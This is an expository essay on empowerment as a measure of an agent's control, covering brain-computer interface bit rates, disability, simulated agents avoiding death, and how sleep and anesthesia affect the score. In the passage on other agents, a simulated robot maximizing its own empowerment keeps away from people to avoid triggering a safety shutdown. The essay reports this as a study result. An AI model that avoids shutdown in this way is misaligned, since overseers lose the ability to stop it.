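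Paralysis can leave the brain's movement signals intact while cutting their path to the muscles. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* describes how implanted brain-computer interfaces bypass the damaged path by reading the signals directly and turning them into an output such as a moving cursor. Reported information rates vary more than 100-fold across people and devices. At the low end, *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (2025) cites earlier work in which a patient chose letters by holding a tone high or low to answer "yes" or "no". The rate was about five bits per minute, or one answer every 12 seconds. A system that read brain signals through the scalp and added a language model reached 46 bits per minute, or 0.77 per second, with locked-in patients who could still control their gaze.

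Implants are faster. Three participants in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the body. He had four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. He picked targets from a grid at 2.90 bits per second by imagining hand movements, and produced 56 words per minute by attempting to speak. At a rough one bit per character of English and six characters per word, including spaces, his speech would carry about 5.6 bits per second, nearly twice the rate he reached with the cursor.

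The company Neuralink has achieved higher rates. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's figure for able-bodied people using a mouse as 8 to 10 bits per second, and reports that one paralyzed participant passed 10 within a week of starting. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reported in October that another participant had reached 11.32.

Antipov warns that laboratories use different tasks and counting methods. These differences can have a large effect on the measured bit rate, even for one person. In *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, a participant using the same implant had a best bit rate of 1.13 with eight targets and 4.15 with 255. A correct choice conveys three bits when there are eight targets and eight bits when there are 255. The figures also describe individuals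 more than patients in general. *Caregivers in implantable brain-computer interface research* reviewed 78 studies of implanted interfaces, and 47 of them had a single participant.

### Why throughput is not empowerment

Throughput is a rate, while empowerment is a total for a chosen horizon. At 2.90 bits per second, a minute of pointing carries 174 bits, but an endpoint measure would count only those whose effects lasted until the end of the minute. It would count letters typed and left on the screen, for example, but not the movements of a cursor that returns to its starting point. An 82% fall in throughput after a stroke also does not mean an 82% fall in empowerment. Given ten seconds, a person who has had a mild stroke may still be able to put a hand almost anywhere on a table, so a score based on the hand's final position might hardly change.

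The task also determines which choices count toward throughput. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) estimates that people typically achieve about 10 bits per second across many tasks, counting only choices that change the task's outcome. In typing, pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't, though it would count toward empowerment if the chosen output included the noise in the room. On the other hand, a cursor has the same throughput whether it is connected to a bank account or to nothing. Throughput limits how much influence can pass through the cursor, but how much reaches the world depends on what the cursor controls.

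Throughput is calculated from people's actual performance, including the effects of hesitation and tiredness. Card and colleagues found that fatigue was one of the factors that affected how accurately their system decoded the man's sentences. Throughput therefore combines the arm's limits with the limits of the person's attention. Empowerment assumes an ideal controller, so a researcher estimating it from pointing data would have to separate the two.

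### Does the measure rank disabled people lower?

Salge and colleagues see it as an advantage of empowerment that its values remain comparable even if an agent's body changes completely. But comparable values also make it possible to rank people by score, and disabled people would often rank lower. In the same surroundings and over the same horizon, a person who can't walk or see scores no higher than an otherwise identical person who can. An assistant that saves whoever has more bits would leave the slow walker behind in a fire. If the same assistant were handing out extra options one at a time, it would help the slow walker first, because a 62nd cell adds more bits than a 222nd.

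One reply is that the score depends on the environment as well as the person, so it can't be a verdict on the person. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) provides some support for this. It gives the example of an explorer who finds the ruins of Machu Picchu and recognizes that humans built them, because the stairs suit human legs and the doors fit human bodies. In the paper's simulations, agents rearranged a world of blocks to raise their own empowerment, and agents with different bodies built visibly different worlds. If people also build for their own bodies, a low score at the foot of a staircase is partly a result of who designed the staircase.

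Suppose a wheelchair user on the grid is on a pavement with a raised curb along its whole north side, and the ground is otherwise open. A walker can step over the curb anywhere and reach 221 cells in ten steps, which gives 7.79 bits. The wheelchair user can reach 121 cells, which gives 6.92 bits. A ramp can reduce or remove this difference without changing either person's body. If a ramp one cell wide is directly in front of the wheelchair, the user can reach all 221 cells. If the ramp is five cells along the pavement, the user can reach 146 cells, or 7.19 bits. If it is ten cells away, it adds no reachable cells within ten steps.

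For the first 280 days after his operation, Card and colleagues' participant could use his brain-computer interface only when a research assistant was there to supervise, and he averaged 3.7 hours a day in two to four sessions a week. After a change in the trial's rules allowed his care partners to connect the equipment, his average rose to 9.5 hours a day with the same electrodes in his brain.

The reply has limits, though, because anyone can use a ramp. A ramp can make the two scores equal but can't put the wheelchair user ahead. A disabled person comes out ahead only with a tool that others lack. Neuralink's fastest participant, for example, outpaces typical mouse users because those users have no implants. A tool may also repair one kind of loss better than another. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a paralyzed man with a brain implant had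 faster valid reactions than 20 people without motor impairments on two tests. He was less accurate than they were on the simpler test, so his interface had made up for slowness more fully than for noise.

Some tools also depend on other people. The man with ALS needs about 20 minutes of setup by his care partners each day, after which he can work alone for up to 19 hours. An assistant computing his score in the morning would have to discount the interface's contribution by the chance that nobody comes to connect it. The reply also doesn't help the slow walker in the fire, because there is no time to build a ramp. A designer would have to forbid the assistant from comparing people's totals.

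An assistant that serves only one person doesn't have to make that comparison. It only has to work out which of its actions would leave that person with more bits, which for the wheelchair user could mean lowering the curb. It might also press a hearing implant on a deaf person who doesn't want one, because an extra sense can raise a score based on the person's own senses but never lower it. Even to recognize the benefit of lowering the curb, the assistant needs an accurate model of the person's body. Salge and Polani warn that a robot must work out what actions a human can take and how they perceive the world, which they call "not a trivial problem." A robot that assumed everyone could step over a curb would compute 7.79 bits for the wheelchair user too, and would calculate no gain from building a ramp.

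## Experiments with agents that avoid death, damage and shutdown

In theory, an agent that maximizes its empowerment avoids death because a dead agent has zero empowerment. But it could still enter a fatal state because it relies on estimates of empowerment and a short horizon. Researchers have tested such agents on balancing tasks and in simulated worlds where they can burn, starve or be shot. Most of these agents are greedy: they always take the action that leads to the next state with the highest estimated empowerment.

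### Balancing without a reward

Jung and colleagues simulated three machines that are hard to keep upright and gave them no reward for staying up.

| Machine | Horizon | Action sequences | Absorbing state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole turned by a motor | 3 steps | 125 | None | Swings up and stays balanced |
| Bicycle | 3 steps | 125 | Leaning more than 12° | Stays up from a wide range of starts |
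| Double pendulum | 5 steps | 243 | None | Swings up into a handstand and holds it |

The pole starts by hanging straight down. Its motor has about half the torque needed to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth first. The simulated motion has no randomness, so nearly every action sequence would end in a different state and all positions would get almost the same score. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to the predicted states, so that very similar results no longer counted as different. They estimated each capacity from 200 random samples per sequence, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Looking only 0.6 seconds ahead, the agent swung the pole upright and kept it there. Its movements nearly matched those of an optimal controller whose explicit goal was to get the pole upright as fast as possible.

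Of the three machines, only the bicycle can enter a state equivalent to death. Once it leans more than 12 degrees, it has fallen and no later action has any effect. Jung and colleagues started it from 143 combinations of lean and tipping speed, and counted a run as successful if the bicycle kept going for 20 seconds. Many of the failures were falls that no rider could have prevented, but one was caused by a small error in the empowerment estimate. When the bicycle started upright but tipping at 20 degrees per second, it recovered from tipping to one side but not to the other. When the estimate used more samples, the bicycle recovered in both cases.

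The other two machines can't die, so they show that an agent will seek control but don't test whether it avoids death. They move upright because a small push there leads to very different positions a moment later. The double pendulum's motor bends it only at the middle joint, and full force in either direction, the only two actions it started with, can't keep it balanced upright. Jung and colleagues therefore added a third action, a conventional balancing controller that works only when the pendulum is already very close to upright. They also chose each horizon by checking how far ahead the agent had to look to get the desired behavior, and set the amount of blur by trial and error.

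The same paper has a small worked example with a dead state. In one of the other states, the agent has two actions, and the published figures are consistent with one action leaving the agent where it is and the other killing it. Of the 32 possible five-step action sequences, 31 end in death. Empowerment is still one bit, because the agent can choose whether to end up alive or dead, and this is true whether survival takes one correct choice or five in a row. If the agent chose sequences uniformly at random, the mutual information would be only about 0.2 bits. Disabling the fatal action would reduce empowerment to zero, so an assistant maximizing the empowerment of a person in this position would leave the danger in place.

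Later methods can handle more complicated machines. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, trained a neural network to predict how strongly a sequence of actions moves the final state in each independent direction. They then applied the formula for a noisy radio channel to every direction and added the results:

E(s) = max over p₁, …, pₖ of ½ Σ log (1 + σᵢpᵢ)

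Here σᵢ is the strength of the agent's control in direction i, and pᵢ is the share of its limited effort that it spends there. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, with empowerment as its reward at every step, rather than acting greedily.

This agent balanced a pole that it saw only as 64-by-64-pixel images. It raised a pole on a cart about as well as agents rewarded for doing so. With a 64-step horizon, it also kept a one-legged hopping robot standing, while one acting at random fell over. Acting at random is a weak comparison. A better one comes from the pendulum, which two earlier methods of estimating empowerment failed to keep upright consistently.

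Zhao and colleagues also propose empowerment as a measure of safety. In their test, a ball can reach its goal through a short, narrow tunnel or by a longer route with a wider tunnel. Its total reward is a reward for reaching the goal plus β times its empowerment. As β rises, the ball chooses the wider tunnel more often. The walls can stop the ball but not damage it, so "safety" here means room to move.

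### Lava in a world of blocks

Salge and colleagues experimented with an agent in a block world loosely based on the game Minecraft. The standard agent can walk, climb one block at a time, and pick up, place or destroy blocks. It dies if it is next to lava, and its commands to move then have no effect. With twelve actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there are about 15 quadrillion possible action sequences, so the program tries 1,000 random ones and counts how many different positions they end in.

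In one experiment, a stream of lava separates the agent from the larger part of its world. The agent usually takes a block from a safe distance, places it over the stream and walks across, although nobody programmed it to build a bridge. Carrying the block and placing it over the lava each give the agent more options, so a greedy agent can find the whole plan one step at a time.

In another experiment, the lava spreads every five turns across a world eight blocks long and three wide. No agent died in about 50 trials. Most agents built an island above the lava, sometimes of only one block, and then did nothing. Others dug a cave and sealed themselves in, or stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Salge and colleagues ran no comparison agent, and they accept that a large penalty for touching lava would probably also have kept an agent alive. They claim that a single drive produced the bridges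 and tunnels as well as the caution. The agents also had a perfect model of how the lava would spread, so these trials did not test whether they would survive with a mistaken one.

The agents that dug caves went through a brief period of low empowerment. In one trial, every action scored very low at around turn 40, just after the agent dropped into its hole. The scores then rose as it dug tunnels. The agent accepted this temporary loss, but it was never incapacitated, because it could keep digging.

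The program treats death in an unusual way. It compares only final positions, so dying beside the lava in one place counts as a different outcome from dying beside it in another. Lava lowers the score by cutting action sequences short. Suppose an agent on the open grid will die after three steps, and the horizon is ten. If its final position counts, it can choose among 25 places to die, which gives a score of 4.64 bits. If all deaths counted as the same state, its score would be zero. Once the agent has died, its score is zero under either method.

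The random sampling also affects which dangers and escapes the agent detects. The program has a 63% chance of finding a position that one sequence in a thousand leads to, but only about a 10% chance if one in ten thousand does. Salge and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent reacts more to nearby changes than to distant ones. But it would also make an agent likely to miss an escape that required a precise series of moves.

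Lava kills outright, so no agent in this world is ever injured. The closest thing to a disability is a version of the agent that can't climb. It usually stays on the surface instead of digging, because it couldn't get back out of a hole. This shows that an agent that can't climb avoids confinement, but not what an agent that can climb would give up to keep that ability.

### Occupying paths instead of keeping options

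Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, compared empowerment with a different drive, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. It rewards an agent for making its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. The agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)], summed over all future steps t

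The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and the discount factor γ, which is below one, makes later steps count for less. Unlike empowerment, which measures what the agent could do, path occupancy measures what it will do. Noise lowers empowerment but raises path occupancy if β is above zero.

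A dead agent has only one action, which is to stay dead. Both entropies are then zero at every later step, so the agent loses everything it could still have gained. An agent loses far less from a temporary incapacity. With γ = 0.99, an agent that normally chooses among nine actions with equal probability loses about 9.6% of its total if it can do nothing for the next ten steps, and all of it if it dies. A five-step endpoint measure would be zero at the start of either the incapacity or death.

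This aversion to death depends on a convention about counting actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tried scoring each step by how evenly the agent spread its choices over the available actions. The best possible score for a step is then zero, and a dead agent always gets it, because a choice with only one option is always perfectly even. Their agent had no reason to stay alive and died very quickly. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, since a living agent with any influence scores more than a dead one.

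The main comparison uses four connected rooms of 25 cells each, with food in one corner of every room. An agent can store up to 100 units of energy and uses one per step. If its energy reaches zero, it can't act again. The empowerment agent had a horizon of five steps and began in the middle of a room with 30 units. It stayed near the middle, where it could reach the most states, went to the food when its energy was low, and repeated the cycle. The agent that maximized path occupancy stored energy and used it to travel through all four rooms, but when it was close to starving, it headed for food with almost no variation.

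Starvation affects the empowerment score in much the same way as lava. The final state includes the agent's position even if it has run out of energy, so low energy reduces the score by limiting how far the agent can move. A five-step horizon can be enough in these rooms, where food is never more than four moves away. In a much larger room, an agent might not react to its falling energy until it was too late to reach food.

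The second comparison used a cart with a pole on top. The run ended if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The empowerment agent looked 0.6 seconds ahead and kept the pole close to upright. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing. An agent rewarded only for staying alive moved much like the empowerment agent.

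These comparisons with empowerment concern where the agents went rather than how long they lived. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did match the lifetimes of the occupancy agent and an agent rewarded for survival, by making the survival agent choose some of its actions at random. In the four rooms, it could act at random 45% of the time and still live as long as the occupancy agent, so surviving there wasn't especially hard.

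Path occupancy can also encourage risk. When half of the cart's track was noisy and β was above zero, the agent spent more time on the noisy half, and with some settings its life expectancy fell significantly. In a version of the four rooms, all actions in one room had the same random results. An agent there has zero one-step empowerment, just as a dead agent does, but its path occupancy can be high. An assistant trying to increase a patient's path occupancy could therefore succeed by that measure even if the patient was thrashing about without any control.

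### When another agent is present

Another agent can reduce an agent's empowerment, and this is hard to prevent when the other agent is unpredictable. Salge and Polani simulated a robot with a safety system that turns it off whenever a person comes too close. They computed the robot's empowerment at each position, using 2,000 random three-step paths to represent what the person might do. Empowerment fell to zero within the shutdown distance, so a robot maximizing its own empowerment would keep away from people. In a second version, the robot's model predicted that the person would move toward the upper left. The area of low empowerment shifted in that direction, and the robot could stay closer to the person on the opposite side while losing less empowerment.

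A safety stop need not damage the robot, and someone can turn the robot back on. If the horizon ends before then, the stop has the same score as destruction. Of the events in these experiments, the stop is the closest to anesthesia, and the robot would try to avoid it. However, Salge and Polani calculated a map of scores but did not run a trial in which a robot chose between a brief shutdown and a lasting loss.

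In 2013, Leu and colleagues built a physical robot to follow a person around a room. It learned how its surroundings responded to its movements, and used a map of its empowerment to adjust its route. It kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person. The danger it avoided was getting stuck. Its designers had programmed it to follow people, so empowerment affected only how it followed them.

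In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues used empowerment to control the player's companion in a dungeon game. Salge and Polani report that the companion always avoided the line of fire when the player could shoot an arrow that would kill it. The companion's model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely. If one of ten actions fired the arrow, the companion's predicted chance of death on the next turn would be 10%, which would reduce its expected empowerment by a tenth. It would then move to any safe position that had more than nine-tenths of the empowerment it would have if it stayed and survived.

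Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced this tendency by having the companion assume "trust", meaning that the player never takes away all of the companion's empowerment. The companion then fled less. However, the assumption also rules out accidents, so a trusting companion could stand in front of a careless archer. An assistant protecting a patient would also mispredict deliberate acts. It would expect an anesthetist not to anesthetize the patient, because anesthesia takes away nearly all of the patient's short-term empowerment.

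The companion could also protect the player, because its program included the player's empowerment as well as its own. It tried to kill enemies that it predicted would shoot and kill the player, and it avoided standing next to the player, where it would be in the way. In Salge and Polani's laser simulation, the robot has a strong reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to walk past it. In both simulations, the person under threat is awake and able to move, and neither includes an injured person whose remaining options the agent could protect.

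Path occupancy can also lead one agent to help another. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent with a pet that moved at random and a fence that only the agent could open or close, using a lever. With β at zero, the fence was open about half the time. With β equal to α, it was open nearly all the time, because the pet's wandering added to the variety of future states. The agent gave up some use of the lever to let the pet roam. But the agent's objective rewarded the unpredictability of the pet's movements, not the pet's control over them, so a pet lying still would have added nothing.

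*Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020) applies empowerment to helping people. Suppose an assistant is helping a person land a simulated spacecraft. Under the empowerment formula, if a crash ended the pilot's control, the pilot's empowerment would fall to zero, so the assistant would have a reason to prevent crashes even without knowing where the pilot wants to land. But a safe landing also reduces the number of places the craft can quickly reach, so an assistant that maximized only the pilot's empowerment might keep the craft in the air. To avoid this, it would also need a reward for landing or a way to give some weight to the pilot's commands.

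## What sleep, anesthesia, intoxication and immobilization do to the channel

The simulated agents in these experiments never sleep, get drunk or have operations, so any conclusion about those conditions has to come from the formulas. The result depends heavily on whether being awake belongs to the controller or to the shell, which the 2005 definition left open.

### Which link each condition breaks

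A person influences their surroundings through a loop of sensing, deciding what to do, moving, and sensing the result. Sleep, anesthesia, intoxication and immobilization break this loop in different places. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review of the anesthetic ketamine, distinguishes between responding, experiencing the surroundings, and having any experience at all. People can lose one of these and keep another, although doctors often judge whether someone is conscious by whether they respond.

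| Condition | Main link it breaks | How long it lasts | Can the person end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Sensing and decision, or action during dreams | About eight hours a night | Not at will, but they can set an alarm beforehand |
| General anesthesia | Sensing and decision, and action if the patient gets a muscle relaxant | The operation and a short recovery | No |
| Drunkenness | Decision | Several hours | No |
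| A cast or splint | One limb's movements | Several weeks | Usually not without help |

Dreaming closely resembles Cannell's example of an agent whose output wire someone has unplugged. In REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, the dreamer may decide to run, but the nerves in the spinal cord don't pass the command on to the legs. *The new science of sleep* notes that the muscles that move the eyes are among the few that escape this paralysis. It describes an experiment in which lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, signaled with their eyes that they were about to clench a hand in the dream. Their brain activity then resembled that of a real clench, although the command didn't reach the hand.

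In the rest of sleep, sensing fades gradually along the path into the brain. According to *Linking the nature and functions of sleep*, sounds activate a sleeper's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, about as strongly as when they are awake. The primary auditory cortex responds much less, and higher regions respond very little or not at all. Whether a sleeper "senses" a noise therefore depends on where along this path the modeler measures the response. The evidence is mixed even at a single point, since *Sleep neuroimaging* cites studies in which the primary sensory cortex still responds during sleep and others in which its response is weaker than in waking.

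General anesthesia often combines an anesthetic, which acts on the brain, with a muscle relaxant, which blocks the signal from nerve to muscle and would paralyze even someone who was wide awake. Recovery is usually quick. In the trial reported in *Effects of right stellate ganglion block combined with topical anesthesia*, patients were responding to commands about 17 minutes after the operation. Other people can sometimes end the condition sooner. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men one of two anesthetics until they stopped responding, then roused them and interviewed them at once. Most had been having experiences of some kind while unresponsive.

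Alcohol impairs judgment and coordination mainly by acting on the brain, and leaves the muscles intact. A cast takes away only what one limb could do, and the wearer can still sense and decide as well as before.

### Where the agent ends and the world begins

Salge and colleagues describe an agent with four variables: its action A, its sensor reading S, its internal state M (which includes its memory), and the state R of its environment. Normally, A depends on S and M. Assuming a free controller removes both dependencies, so nothing in M can affect the score.

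If the modeler records sleep in M, a sleeping person gets the same score as a waking one. The calculation covers what the body could do if something else chose its movements, and a sleeping body could get up and walk. If the modeler records sleep in R instead, it is treated as a fact about the world, like a locked door. In that model no action has any effect while the person is asleep, so every action has the same outcome and the capacity is zero. Modelers usually treat dead agents the same way.

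Newer definitions also leave the choice open. For example, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score a state of the world but don't specify whether that state should include the human's wakefulness.

The same choice has a physical version. Suppose "action" means the nerve signal that arrives at the muscles. The brain, spinal cord and everything else before that point then belong to the ideal controller. Sleep, the paralysis of dreams, anesthetics and alcohol all act before that point, so they don't lower the score. Even a drunk person's stagger has no effect on it, because the stagger starts in the brain and an ideal controller could walk the same legs in a straight line. Car keys would add as much to a drunk person's score as to a sober one's, since the ideal controller drives equally well for both. Muscle relaxants and casts act after that point, so they still lower the score.

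With this boundary, a muscle relaxant reduces a surgical patient's score to zero, while an anesthetic doesn't lower it at all. Once a patient has had the relaxant, an assistant using this measure would see no benefit in also giving the anesthetic, which the patient would strongly want. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, reports on a large British audit of people who accidentally became aware during surgery. This happened to about one patient in 8,000 with a muscle relaxant and one in 136,000 without. Only patients who had received a relaxant suffered psychological trauma, and they found the paralysis more distressing than any pain. Such a patient can sense and decide but can't act, so their score is zero wherever the modeler draws the boundary. A paralyzed patient who is safely unconscious also scores zero,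 so the measure can't distinguish the two.

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* recommends a realistic model of the agent, which moves the agent's boundary inward. Such a model would predict almost no output from a sleeper before morning, so the score would be close to zero. This correction lowers the score for death, but it also lowers it for sleep. Over a short horizon, the formula doesn't distinguish a disassembled mind from an unplugged wire, although anyone can plug the wire back in.

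The boundary can move only so far inward. A complete model of the brain would predict a waking person's actions as well as a sleeper's, so nothing would be free to vary and everyone would always score zero. The modeler has to leave some part of the person free, and the natural compromise is to make that freedom depend on the brain's condition. A waking person can choose any action, a sleeper can choose none, and a drunk person's choices sometimes come out wrong. If alcohol changes one intended move in ten to one of the other four at random, the one-step score on the open grid falls from 2.32 to 1.65 bits.

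This compromise requires a judgment about which failures of the brain count as malfunctions and which count as the person's own choices. Sleep seems an easy case, drunkenness is harder, and panic, stubbornness or grief would be harder still. The same difficulty is more visible in measures of goal-based power, because they need an explicit model of how rationally people behave.

### A day with eight hours of sleep

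Suppose the modeler counts sleep as part of the world. A person on the open grid can make one move an hour but sleeps for the first eight hours of the day. While asleep, they stay where they are whatever move the controller picks.

| Horizon | Endpoint, awake throughout | Endpoint, asleep first | Trajectory, awake throughout | Trajectory, asleep first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 7.18 bits | 0 | 18.58 bits | 0 |
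| 9 steps | 7.50 | 2.32 | 20.90 | 2.32 |
| 12 steps | 8.29 | 5.36 | 27.86 | 9.29 |
| 16 steps | 9.09 | 7.18 | 37.15 | 18.58 |
| 24 steps | 10.23 | 9.09 | 55.73 | 37.15 |

With a horizon of eight steps or fewer, a sleeping person scores zero on both measures, the same as someone who has died. With nine steps, the sleeper scores above zero. Over the full 24 steps, sleep more than halves the number of cells the person could reach, from 1,201 to 545. The endpoint score is the logarithm of that number, so it falls by only 1.14 bits, or 11%. The trajectory measure counts every waking step equally, so it falls by exactly a third.

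On the endpoint measure, sleep reduces the score by a smaller fraction as the horizon lengthens. Over a week, sleeping eight hours a night lowers the score from 15.79 to 14.63 bits, or about 7%. The loss in bits hardly grows after the first day, because sleep always removes about five-ninths of the reachable cells, while the total score keeps rising. On the trajectory measure, the loss remains one third of the score however many nights the horizon includes.

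Empowerment experiments have used horizons much shorter than a night. Jung and colleagues' pole-balancing agent looked 0.6 seconds ahead, and eight hours of sleep lasts 48,000 times as long. An assistant with that horizon and this model of sleep would calculate the same empowerment for a person in the middle of a night's sleep as for a dead one.

The time of day at which the horizon ends matters if the output is what the person senses. Suppose the person is awake for 16 hours and then sleeps for eight. If the output is their position on the grid, the 24-step endpoint score is 9.09 bits, just as when sleep came first. But if the output is the person's perception of their position, and a sleeper perceives nothing, the score is zero despite the 16 hours of free movement, because the person is asleep at the final step. Extending the horizon by one hour, so that the person is awake again at the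 end, raises the score to 9.26 bits.

All these losses depend on the assumption that the person can't avoid sleeping. If the model treats sleep as a choice, being able to sleep doesn't reduce empowerment, because an ideal controller can stay awake. A person who is awake in bed then has the full 10.23 bits, and drops to 9.09 on falling asleep. Real people can't stay awake indefinitely, so this model overstates what they can do.

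### How close to zero real people are

The zeros in the table are based on the assumption that a sleeper's actions have no effect. Experiments suggest this assumption is nearly right for deep sleep and less accurate for lighter stages.

Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, played a real or made-up word about every ten seconds to napping people. The 21 healthy volunteers and 27 people with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleepiness and frequent lucid dreams, were told to smile three times for one kind of word and frown three times for the other. Sensors on the face detected the muscle contractions. Minutes with words alternated with silent minutes, which showed how often the same movements occurred by chance.

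The last column of the table below gives a rough calculation for the healthy volunteers. It treats a missing answer as a lost symbol and a wrong answer as a reversed one, so a response rate r and an accuracy a give r(1 − H(a)) bits per word.

| Stage | Responses with words | Responses in silence | Median accuracy | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 78.8% | 1.5% | 94.2% | 0.54 |
| N1 (falling asleep) | 22.2% | 1.5% | 83.3% | 0.08 |
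| N2 (light sleep) | 4.7% | 1.9% | 84.5% | 0.02 |
| REM, not lucid | 6.5% | 2.2% | Too few answers | – |
| N3 (deep sleep) | 0.2% | 0.9% | Too few answers | – |

In light sleep, the healthy volunteers conveyed roughly a thirtieth of the information they conveyed while awake. In deep sleep, they responded no more often to words than they did during silence. People with narcolepsy responded far more often, to 20% of the words in light sleep and 53% during lucid dreams. However, only 65% of their answers in lucid dreams were correct, and guessing would give 50%. The accuracy figures cover only people who answered at least three times, so the calculation probably overstates how much information a typical sleeper conveys. None of the healthy volunteers reported on waking that they had been answering.

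Lucid dreamers can also answer questions that they haven't heard before. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) tested 36 people in four laboratories over 57 sessions. In one case they asked a dreaming 19-year-old for eight minus six, and within three seconds he answered by moving his eyes left and right twice. They made 158 attempts after the sleeper had signaled that they were lucid. The sleepers answered correctly in 18.4% of these, answered wrongly in 3.2%, gave an unclear signal in 17.7% and didn't respond in 60.1%. All 29 correct answers came from six people. In another 379 attempts without any sign of lucidity, the researchers got one correct answer, one wrong one, 11 unclear signals and 366 silences. An ordinary dreamer's empowerment is therefore very close to zero, at least for a task like this.

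These experiments don't measure empowerment directly, because they track information from the researchers' questions to the sleepers' faces, while empowerment concerns what a person could do to the world. But a correct answer requires sensing, decision and action to work together, so each one shows that they can do so during sleep. The effect a sleeper could have depends on the room. A smile in the dark changes nothing, unless the face sensors are connected to a lamp that it can turn on.

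Researchers use the isolated forearm technique to find out whether patients under anesthesia can respond. Before giving the muscle relaxant, they inflate a cuff around the patient's upper arm so that the drug can't reach the forearm. They then ask the patient to move that hand. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, combined 22 studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. This figure is probably much too high for modern surgery, because they judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens inadequate. They also rated the quality of the studies as low.

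Studies of routine practice give lower rates. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) responded to commands after doctors inserted a breathing tube, and five of the 12 squeezed a second time to report pain. Those who responded tended to be younger, so Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test on people aged 18 to 40, and 37 of 338 (11%) responded (13% of the women and 6% of the men). The researchers also read the patients a nonsense statement as a control. Thirteen patients moved only after the command, but four moved only after the nonsense, so a few of the "responses" were probably coincidence. None of the patients remembered the commands after surgery, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Both studies tested patients shortly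 after the tube went in, which is a strong stimulus, so they are weaker evidence about the middle of an operation.

Pandit points out that these patients move their free hand when someone asks, but rarely on their own, even to show that they are awake. Patients under similarly light anesthesia without a muscle relaxant often jerk or grimace during surgery, but in two trials with 300 patients in total, none moved on command. An ideal controller could use the free hand at any time, so the formula would assign the forearm patient at least one bit throughout, even though the actual patient seems to need someone else to ask first.

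Volunteers who receive an anesthetic without surgery seem more thoroughly cut off from their surroundings. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports interviews with 40 people who had stopped responding on one of three drugs. Twenty-four described dreams or similar experiences, and none described anything from the room. They may still have had brief contact with the room and forgotten it, as the forearm patients did.

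People with severe brain injuries may be unable to respond visibly for months or years. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 adults at six centers, half of them more than about eight months after their injury. They asked patients to imagine actions such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for matching brain activity with a scanner or scalp electrodes. Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) had brain activity that matched the commands.

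The true proportion could be higher, because the test misses many people. It detected only 38% of the 112 patients who visibly obeyed commands, perhaps because it requires several minutes of sustained attention. The proportion could also be lower among patients in general, because those tested had survived and reached specialized centers, and the rate varied from 2% at one center to 45% at another. *Can she hear me?* (2026) applies "up to one in four" to patients diagnosed as awake but unaware. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply closer to one in five for patients in a coma or vegetative state, since over half of the hidden responders had shown some sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes.

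A score of zero accurately describes what such a patient can do with their muscles, but it is misleading as a score for the whole person. Someone who can imagine tennis for "yes" and rest for "no" in a brain scanner can send one bit per question, as long as the scanner is running and somebody acts on the answer. An assistant that counted only muscle signals would see no gain from bringing the scanner. If it modeled the patient's decisions separately from their muscles, it could recognize that the scanner replaces the lost path from decisions to actions.

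### What the standard measure penalizes

Each condition's effect on the channel depends on whether the modeler counts the brain as part of the agent or part of the world. The table assumes that the person is currently in the condition, and that a sleeping or anesthetized person has no effective actions if the brain is part of the world.

| Condition | Brain left to the ideal controller | Brain counted as part of the world |
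|---|---|---|
| Sleep | No loss | Zero until the person wakes |
| Anesthetic alone | No loss | Zero until the person recovers |
| Anesthetic with a muscle relaxant | Zero until the relaxant wears off | Zero until the person recovers |
| Drunkenness | No loss | Partial loss, as from noisy actions |
| Cast or splint | Loss of what only that limb could do | The same loss |

The phrase "zero until" applies when the horizon ends before the person recovers. With a longer horizon, the endpoint measure falls by the amount the missing steps would have added, as on the grid.

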